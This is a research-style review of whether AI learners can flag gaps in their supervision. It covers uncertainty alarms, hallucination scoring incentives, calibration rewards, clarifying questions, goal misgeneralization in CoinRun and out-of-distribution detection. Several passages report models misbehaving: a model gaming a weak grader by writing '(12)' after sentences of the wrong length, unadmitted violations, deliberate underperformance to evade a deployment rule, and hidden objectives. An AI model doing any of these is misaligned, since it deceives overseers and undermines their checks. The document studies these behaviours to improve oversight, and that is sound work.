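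The combined score improved less and less as models grew, which the study attributes to overconfidence. The rate of confident errors fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose. The error in the bounds from the ensemble of heads also jumped at 32 billion parameters. These results don't suggest that growth alone will make uncertainty estimates reliable.

### Choosing questions and raising an alarm

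All the active-learning experiments above use doubt to rank questions. Because the number of questions is fixed, the system only has to estimate which candidates are more doubtful than the others. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, the system sends the rater exactly one pair per prompt, however large or small the variances are, so it never has to decide whether a question is necessary.

An alarm has to decide in each case whether to go off, which means comparing the doubt with a threshold. Suppose the supervision leaves the right behavior undetermined in 50 of 1,000 cases, and 30 of these gaps are among the 50 cases with the highest uncertainty scores. A learner that asks about the 50 highest-scoring cases finds 30 gaps, twelve times the 2.5 that random choice would find on average. But an alarm that goes off for the same 50 cases misses the other 20 gaps, and each of those may lead to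 a wrong action without warning.

Ranking also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If every variance in a batch shrinks to a hundredth of its value, the order stays the same and the system picks the same questions, but an alarm set at the old level stops going off. *RewardUQ* had to choose this scale separately for different methods, with β = 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout but 0.5 for the Laplace approximation. The developer can tune such a constant on cases with known answers, but it may no longer fit when the cases change.

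Suppose a developer finds that an alarm set at a variance threshold of 0.05 catches nearly all errors on ordinary prompts. Then users begin asking about a new subject. The training comparisons on this subject never separated accuracy from a confident tone, and every head relies on tone. Three heads give probabilities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92 that people will prefer a confident wrong answer. The variance is about 0.0003, so the alarm does not go off. A learner choosing questions would also pass over this case, but it would ask about something else and might return to the subject later, while the alarm has only one chance to catch the error.

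An estimate of a model's doubt can be right on average without picking out the model's errors, or the reverse. Gleave and Irving's ensemble was well calibrated but ranked its errors poorly. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, describes the opposite case, a confidence score that is too high overall but still separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Such a score is useful for choosing among answers. The survey also calls rules that trigger an action at a fixed threshold simple but brittle.

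*RewardUQ* comes closest to testing whether a system can warn that its supervision is too thin. It tunes its methods on one dataset and then counts confident errors on a benchmark from another source, but both consist of fairly ordinary prompts for a chat assistant. A stricter test would set the warning threshold on some kinds of cases, hold out another kind on which two rules that fit the training data disagree, and count how many of the resulting errors the system reports.

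A developer could avoid the threshold by sending a fixed share of cases to people, such as the most doubtful 1 percent each day. The estimates would then only have to rank cases, which they do better than trigger an alarm, and the workload would stay predictable. But the number of reports would not depend on the number of gaps. If the Soviets repainted all their tanks, the system would still send its operators only ten photographs out of every thousand.

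## The view that a model can be trained to say what it has not been told

An operator who receives the most doubtful photographs still has to work out why they are doubtful. If a clouded Soviet tank scores 0.5, the operator can't tell from the score that the training set has no clouded Soviet tanks. A language model could report that they are missing, and its supervisor would then know what kind of photograph to add. Supporters of this approach argue that large models already represent a good deal about their tasks and their own limits, so developers mainly need to train them to report it.

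Some evidence supports the premise. In its review of earlier work, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments that found a causal link between models' reports about themselves and their internal states. But a model may be able to judge how reliable its answers are without being able to identify what its supervisor left out.

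### Missing facts and missing instructions

A model can be unsure because it doesn't know a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, or because nobody has told it which answer the user wants. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example of the second case, in which a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward and the table lists different figures for 2018 and 2019. The model may read both figures correctly and still have no basis for choosing between them.

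As with the clouded and dusty tanks, a model can be 50 percent confident in both cases, but the right responses differ. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error or an abstention earns 0, and each question to the user subtracts 0.1. Asking "Which year?" leads to a right answer and earns 0.9, while guessing earns 0.5 on average. Asking the user for the birthday loses 0.1 and gains nothing, because the user doesn't know it either.

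*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the best-known work on why models guess, deals only with missing facts. It gives the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. The paper's definition of an error doesn't cover this case because it depends only on the prompt and the response. The paper relates such hidden context to aleatoric uncertainty. That fits a system that can't ask the user what they meant, but if the system can ask, one reply removes the uncertainty, which makes it epistemic.

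Training a model to recognize missing facts should help somewhat with missing instructions, since low confidence can prompt it to look for the cause. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that try to work out whether their confusion comes from a knowledge gap, a limit on their abilities or an ambiguous request. But the training can also hide the ambiguity. If the answer key for a set of financial questions always uses the latest year, a model can learn to answer "2019" with 95 percent confidence and be perfectly calibrated on that test, even though a user's question that doesn't name a year is still ambiguous.

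### How marking schemes reward guessing

Suppose a model is 60 percent sure of an answer. If a right answer earns one mark and anything else earns none, guessing earns 0.6 marks on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess, as it should even if it were only 1 percent sure. If a wrong answer loses 3 marks, a guess at 60 percent earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 marks on average, so the model should abstain.

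In general, with a penalty L for errors, a guess that has probability p of being right is worth p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

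Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after years of work on the problem. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model infer them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these, but developers compare models on benchmarks that favor guessing over abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

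OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns show how the models would score with penalties for errors if their behavior stayed the same.

| Model | Abstains | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −0.04 | −0.56 |
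| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −0.51 | −2.01 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. With either penalty it scores far lower, and a program that always abstained would score higher than both models.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on four leading models of late 2025 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper published in *Nature*. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

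They also tested a simple remedy: having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers conflict. Without a stated penalty, the remedy lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 percent, which would put off a developer who looks at accuracy. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. The experiment supports the claim that scoring affects which remedies look worthwhile. It didn't test whether developers would adopt those remedies, or whether training under the new scoring would produce a model that abstains when it should.

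Other researchers think that incentives are only part of the explanation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers don't always come from guessing, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions. If a model is 95 percent sure of a popular myth, a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer won't stop it from answering. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* presents training and scoring incentives as one of three complementary explanations. Another is that training on human ratings adds errors because people prefer answers that agree with them. The third rests on a proof that no language model can match every computable true answer. That proof limits how often a model can be right, but it needn't prevent a model from admitting doubt. For example, a program that always outputs "I don't know" states no falsehoods.

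Kalai and colleagues note that real users rarely state a penalty for errors. A model then has to judge how serious an error would be without being told.

### Rewards for stated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with the same all-or-nothing mark. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model write an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and give it

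reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts.

A model with a 60 percent chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if it states 60 percent, but only about 0.21 if it states 99 percent. In general, if its chance of being right is p, it gets its highest average score, p², by stating p. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing its most probable answer.

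Not every penalty for miscalibration has this property. The logarithmic score also favors honest probabilities, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaced the squared term, the answer with a 60 percent chance of being correct would earn about −0.07 on average, even if the model stated its confidence as 60 percent. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers instead.

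Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on the same kind of question and on six other sets of questions, including mathematics, science and trivia.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
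|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. On the other, unfamiliar tasks it roughly halved the error, whereas training with the ordinary reward increased it. The remaining error of 0.21 means that stated confidence and actual accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. The confidence also ranked answers only moderately well. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the other tasks, the right one has the higher confidence about 68 percent of the time. The model sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question.

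Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty, its calibration error on the training task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. In a second experiment, they first showed the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis, then trained it on mathematics. This version had the lowest calibration error on other subjects, 0.18, but its accuracy on them fell from 47.8 percent before training to 43.8 percent.

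Later methods vary the same idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards "I don't know" directly. It reports that a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models.

None of these rewards trains a model to identify what kind of gap it faces. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A model that states 50 percent confidence in the 2019 figure already gets all the reward it can for its confidence, and gets no more for adding that the year is missing.

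### Training models to ask

Teaching a model to ask questions requires a different kind of training, though early work relied on instructions alone. In 2023, Li and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to interview people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a form should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions on new cases. The study had 388 participants across all methods. The interviews led to better predictions than a paragraph written by the user in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three domains, though not always significantly.

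The study also showed that people can misstate what they want. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Concrete cases sometimes reveal preferences that people state wrongly in general terms, which is one reason to have the model invent borderline examples.

GPT-4 was instructed to ask questions in these interviews, so it didn't have to work out whether it needed to. More recent work trains models to decide when to ask. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes one method, which simulates the rest of the conversation with artificial users and scores each possible question by the accuracy of the final answer. The method then trains the model to prefer useful questions and to ask only when necessary. This scoring gives a question credit for later benefits that a grader who saw only the next reply would miss.

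*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* treats deciding whether to ask and writing the question as separate skills. A model might notice that the carryforward question is incomplete but then ask which currency the user prefers. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't show which of several questions helped. The paper's method, CIGAsk, therefore uses one reward for choosing between asking and answering, and grades each question by how well it recovers the missing fact. *SpeakRL* (2025) also rewards both when and what a model asks, and reports more completed tasks with shorter dialogues.

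Training can produce very large gains on the kind of task it uses. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests models on working out what a speaker in a dialogue is referring to. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9 percent of clear cases and failed to ask in 73.9 percent of ambiguous ones. One trained version asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and it stopped after the right number of questions 98 percent of the time.

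That means the model almost never asked a needless question or missed a gap, but the cases came from the same sort of dialogue as the training data. Even there, how many questions the model asked was less stable than whether it asked at all. In one reinforcement learning run, it gradually stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84 percent of the cases that needed two or three.

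These methods also depend on the developer knowing where the gaps are. To train a model to ask for a missing year, someone has to supply questions that omit the year and a way to check the replies. A model could become very good at detecting missing years and restaurant bookings without a time, yet fail to detect a kind of gap that was absent from its training.

A model can also report an ambiguity without asking a question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) train models to list the possible readings of a request with an answer to each. For the carryforward question, the response would give both years and both amounts. The reward favors covering all valid answers when a request is ambiguous and avoiding spurious alternatives when it is clear. Training needs only the sets of valid answers. The models covered more valid answers than the baselines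 did on conversational questions and on translating requests into formal queries. The list resembles a version space written in plain language. It works well when the user can pick out the right answer, but a robot can't both put the bowl in the microwave and leave it on the counter.

### Honesty reports after a task

A clarifying question has to come before the model acts, but OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession" that a system message requests after the model has answered. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgments. Of everything these methods produce, this last part is the closest to a direct statement of what the model hasn't been told.

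A separate reward model scores only the honesty of the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and get more by admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this makes honesty the easiest strategy. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task honestly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Afterwards, the model can easily show how it cheated. If the reward model accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than a lie that works half the time.

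OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a weak grader that counted words badly. The task was to write a letter with sentences of alternating lengths. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at catching violations in the letters as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

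OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks that were unlike those in training and were meant to provoke cheating, disobedience and other misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases. This appears to be a percentage of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported would be higher. For example, if the model broke its instructions in a fifth of the cases, it would have concealed or overlooked 22 percent of the violations.

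Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to report the misbehavior as a failure to follow instructions. Confessions appeared to get worse on tests of deliberate underperformance, but in most of those misses the model admitted giving wrong answers, though not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. The benefit thus extended to most of the unfamiliar tests, though all of them targeted specific kinds of misconduct.

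Confessions are much less convincing as reports of thin supervision. According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A model can confess to knowingly writing "(12)" after a ten-word sentence because it has the evidence in front of it, but if it sees only one reading of an ambiguous instruction, it has nothing to confess. The field for ambiguities prompts the model to look for other readings, but the main results measure admitted violations, not whether the model identifies the right ambiguity.

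The argument that honesty is easiest has a similar weakness. An assurance of good conduct doesn't come with the kind of evidence that lets a grader verify an admission of guilt. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, one reader points out that a false claim that all is well is as hard to check as the original answer. He expects confessions to help with today's obvious cheating but much less with far more capable systems.

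Some training in honest reporting carries over to questions it didn't cover. *Split Personality Training* describes an experiment in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. The paper's own method trains a small set of added weights to produce the honest reports. These weights are switched off while the main model works, so training them can't degrade its answers.

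A developer who wants a model to report when its supervision is too thin probably has to reward those reports explicitly. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already reported some failures and rewarded it only for solving arithmetic puzzles. This reward did not determine how often the model admitted failure. Across 20 repetitions of the same training, it solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

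The instability also affected a phrase unrelated to admitting failure. Feng and colleagues taught the model to use "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when, and after further training the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90 percent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

### Plausible reports about the wrong gap

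A good verbal report saves the supervisor from having to diagnose the problem. If a model reports "I have seen no Soviet tanks under cloud", the supervisor knows what kind of photograph to supply. This addresses Young's complaint that a single number can't distinguish a need for more data from a need for different data. The supervisor can also correct a mistaken premise, for instance by replying that the task concerns the crew, not the tank.

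The same fluency can mislead. Suppose the tank system has learned to detect brightness rather than tanks, and it outputs the question "Should I count damaged tanks?" Because the question sounds careful, the operator may answer it and feel that the instructions are now complete. A score of 0.5 on the wrong case would be much less reassuring. Rewarding sensible-looking questions could make this problem worse, because a grader who doesn't know the real gap can judge only whether a question seems reasonable.

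Models do produce detailed reports that have no basis. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained models to imitate others with implanted quirks, such as hidden goals, and checked whether the imitators would confess to those quirks. A control model that had imitated a harmless teacher also gave a specific and alarming confession, but it matched no implanted quirk, and its details largely followed the question asked. Among the imitators of the 14 quirky models, confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the prompt.

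An operator can test a clarifying question by giving the model each possible reply in turn. If the model labels the clouded Soviet tank "American" whether or not damaged tanks count, the question had no bearing on that case. If "2018" and "2019" lead it to different figures, the question about the year was useful. This test is easy to run, but it covers only the questions the model asks. Barak and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for confessions. A confession may be honest about everything the developers ask and still omit a problem the developers never thought to ask about.

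## The case against relying on the signal, and whether a learner can flag what it cannot represent

A model may also fail to report a problem because its training never taught it to represent that problem. A network can sort the 200 tank photographs perfectly by brightness, so training doesn't require it to distinguish the types of tank. If it then processes a Soviet tank and an American tank, both photographed under clouds, in the same way, its confidence will be the same for both. So will any distance, spread of scores or written explanation that depends on its internal features. Skeptics conclude that the signal is likely to fail where people need it, because the training that left the gap also shaped the detector.

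They would rely more on broader supervision, which here means labeling some photographs of Soviet tanks under cloud, and on checks from outside the model. For example, testers might darken a photograph to see whether the answer changes, or a separate monitor might examine the photographs directly.

### An agent that runs past the coin

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

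In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for the gap in training that permits this. Goal misgeneralization is hard for a warning signal to catch because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal has no difficulty to report, whereas one that has lost its abilities may get stuck or act erratically.

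Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different goals, neither of which involved the coin. A detector that looked for disagreement between them would have raised an alarm at the wall.

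Asking for help can misgeneralize too. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. The model was supposed to ask the user for the unknown values. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least once, then answer".

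### Asking for help at the wall

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent would ask for help in time. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin anywhere. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. At any step, it could ask the expert to choose its action. There was no penalty for asking, but they compared methods for deciding when to ask at equal rates of asking.

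Five methods used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. In one, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, and in another, when the entropy of its action probabilities rose above a threshold. The thresholds were percentiles of the values recorded on the training levels. With the 20th percentile, for instance, the agent asked on about 20 percent of steps.

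All five methods helped the agent get the coin more often, by about the same amount. But the agent asked for help mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level. In training, reaching the wall had meant reaching the coin, which ended the level. Being at the wall with the game still running was probably the first situation the agent found unfamiliar, and by then it had passed the coin.

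Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores each new input by its distance from that point. They tested one version on the raw game image and another on the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. Both beat the uncertainty methods, though the raw-image version did so only slightly.

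An agent that asked at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the uncertainty methods and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. Suppose a level takes 100 steps, the coin is at step 50 and the agent asks 20 times. An agent that asks at random will ask about ten of those questions before the coin, but one that asks 18 at the wall has at most two left for the earlier part. The anomaly detector that used the agent's features also spread its questions over the whole level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its questions and the coin's appearance. A method can therefore improve an agent's results considerably without detecting the gap, so it is essential to compare it with random asking.

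### Whether the agent's features included the coin

To see how well an agent could do by asking at the right moments, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the test levels themselves. Each decided at every step whether the agent or the expert should act. One saw the raw image and the other saw only the agent's internal features. Neither would be a realistic solution, because a developer who could train on the new situations would have less need for a warning about them. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. But they asked at very different times:

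| What the policy saw | Share of steps with a request, coin present | Share of steps with a request, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the image requested help only when the coin was present. The policy that received the agent's features requested help about half as often with the coin present as without it, and tended to do so near ledges. Many of the coins lay on ledges, so letting the expert choose where to land worked well even without information about the coin's location. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't capture the coin. They argue that if an agent's features are this poor, any method for requesting help that is added after training without further supervision will be fundamentally limited.

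That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The features came from a single layer near the output, and an earlier layer may have represented the coin. The policy also learned to win the game, not to find coins, so it might have ignored a weak signal of the coin if ledges worked nearly as well. Training a simple classifier to detect the coin from the features would be a more direct test.

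### The same comparison in 19 environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark, YRC-Bench ("yield and request control"), to test whether any method works well in general. It covers three grid navigation tasks, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. They compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for when to ask. Unlike the earlier CoinRun experiment, the benchmark subtracts a penalty for each step on which the expert acts, and it averages performance over a range of penalties.

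The most successful method came first in only three of the 19 environments. The 23 methods include seven versions of Deep SVDD and five rules based on the agent's action scores, so similar methods may have split the wins. But that can't explain why asking at random, at a rate chosen beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

A method's threshold for asking for help has to be set before the test conditions are known. Danesh and colleagues simulated those conditions on the training levels, using an undertrained version of the agent as the one needing help and the original agent as the expert. Choosing the threshold from true test results instead brought little improvement in most environments, with CoinRun one of two exceptions. Replacing the method with an asking policy trained on the test levels brought large gains in ten of the 19 environments, which shows that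 the standard signals fell well short of what was possible there.

In 15 of the 19 environments, policies trained on the test levels did better when they saw the raw observations than when they saw only the agent's features or action probabilities. This makes it less likely that the CoinRun result was peculiar to one game, and supports the skeptics' preference for a monitor with its own view of the situation. But these policies had learned from the test levels what to look for in the raw observations. The raw-image anomaly detector in CoinRun had no such training and did little better than action uncertainty, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels.

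### Classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

Image classifiers had shown similar weaknesses before. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared common uncertainty methods on test images distorted in 16 ways, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out examples, was well calibrated on ordinary images but much less so as the distortion grew. Ensembles held up best, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Most methods gave confident wrong answers when networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on an entirely different dataset.

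The good result for ensembles applies only partly to cases that the supervision left undetermined. A blurred image contains less evidence, so networks that learned similar rules may still disagree. But a photo of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day can be perfectly sharp, and networks that all learned to classify by brightness will label the tank American.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to this problem in deep networks generally. Models with the same test accuracy may behave differently in use, and a developer who trains only one model never sees the difference. The 25 reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues are a later example.

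Theoretical results show that whether a system can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs depends on the conditions. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that no method can learn to do this in certain settings and identifies practical settings in which it is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which lets the number of examples needed vary from one problem to another.

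Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that building a detector from an ordinary classifier is a mistake in principle. The classifier's confidence reflects doubt about which known label to choose, and distance between features reflects how unusual an input is in terms of the features the classifier has learned. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane "dog" if the airplane shares the features the network uses to identify dogs. They argue that larger models, ensembles and extra training on unusual examples don't fix this problem.

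In one demonstration, a detector used the distances between features in a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks to detect dogs. It gave a random dog a higher anomaly score than a random familiar image only about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training had never required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

They also measured how much of the error no distance rule could fix. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has, and it still confused many images in the harder datasets. Another part of the error came from features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that best revealed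 one unfamiliar dataset made others harder to detect, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar data will appear.

### What broader supervision can and can't replace

Langosco and colleagues found that broader supervision greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, even when they placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. Partial variety was less effective in a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese. When the cheese could be anywhere in a small region in one corner, the mouse kept heading for the corner. It stopped relying on location only once the region was quite large.

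*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a way to learn more from rare but informative levels. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, so an agent loses little by failing on rare levels. Minimax regret training gives these levels more influence by trying to reduce the agent's largest shortfall on any level. It still needs levels on which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behavior.

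Developers can provide such levels only if they realize that the coin's position might matter. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. Its data would not show whether Alice wants restaurants or wants to meet wherever she prefers, and few developers would have thought to include a pandemic. Outside checks often have the same limitation. Because Langosco and colleagues knew the coin was the goal and varied it, they could show that the critic ignored it. The main reason to want a signal from the learner is that it might reveal gaps nobody has anticipated, and the skeptics' alternatives can do only part of that job.

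### Questions about the wind

A learner that notices every gap may ask many irrelevant questions before it reaches one that matters. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system learning human values that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It doesn't ask whether happy-looking figures need brains until "long after the programmers lost interest". If a system finds 1,000 gaps, only ten of which matter, and asks about them in random order, its first useful question will come at around number 91, on average.

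The CoinRun agent apparently failed to register the coin, but an agent that recorded every detail would find something unfamiliar in nearly every level.

Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. A child who hears "horse" while looking at three different horses doesn't normally conclude that the word covers all animals, because three animals chosen at random would rarely all be horses. Soares also returns to the hope that a system could use its own model of people to pick out the questions that matter. Large language models now supply some of the knowledge about people that this requires, and Merker and colleagues' robot used one to pick out such questions.

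### Training rules to differ on purpose

Pretraining also weakens the skeptics' argument that the learner will lack the necessary features. The CoinRun agent learned only from CoinRun, while a large model has usually learned to distinguish tanks from weather before anyone fine-tunes it on a narrow task. The developer still has to make the model consider more than one of the rules that those features allow.

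Lee and colleagues developed DivDis, a method that trains one network with two or more heads, each of which has to fit the labeled examples. The method also needs unlabeled cases from the setting where the system will work, and training penalizes the heads if their predictions on these cases are statistically related. The system then requests labels for the cases on which the heads differ most and keeps the most accurate head.

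Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could reverse the brightness rule on the new photographs without using any other feature. Suppose the unlabeled photographs contain all four combinations of tank and weather equally often. A brightness head and its opposite always disagree, but either answer can be inferred from the other, so they share one bit of information. A brightness head and a tank-type head agree on half the photographs, and neither answer gives information about the other. The penalty therefore favors the second pair.

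Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs with the same flaw as the tank data. Every waterbird in training appeared against water and every landbird against land. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4 percent accurate, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. In another task, each example paired a handwritten digit with a picture of a car or truck, and one well-chosen label was enough to identify the better head.

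The unlabeled cases also reduce the problem of irrelevant questions, because the heads learn to differ in ways that change the answers on cases the system will meet. But the unlabeled cases have to include the missing combinations, so someone has to collect photographs of Soviet tanks under cloudy skies, though they don't have to label the photographs or know that they matter. This is easier than broadening the supervision, but it doesn't help with a kind of case that first appears after training.

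*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that success depends heavily on the unlabeled data and the choice of pretrained network. It compared DivDis with D-BAT, a method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains one network normally and then trains a second to contradict it on the unlabeled cases. D-BAT worked best when the misleading rule was always wrong on those cases, and DivDis when it was right half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the data departed from these conditions. Using the second-best pretrained network instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and adding more than two rules did not meaningfully improve results.

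Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of diverse rules may contain no good one. Suppose the right answers on two new cases are yes and yes. The rules "yes, no", "no, yes" and "no, no" differ from each other on at least half the cases, but none gets more than one answer right.

This is a serious problem for choosing a rule, but less so for raising an alarm. The three rules in the example disagree about both cases, so a learner that asks whenever its rules disagree would ask about both. Benoit and colleagues measured the accuracy of the best rule and did not count warnings. Arbitrarily diverse rules would still make an alarm less useful, because they would set it off in almost every case.

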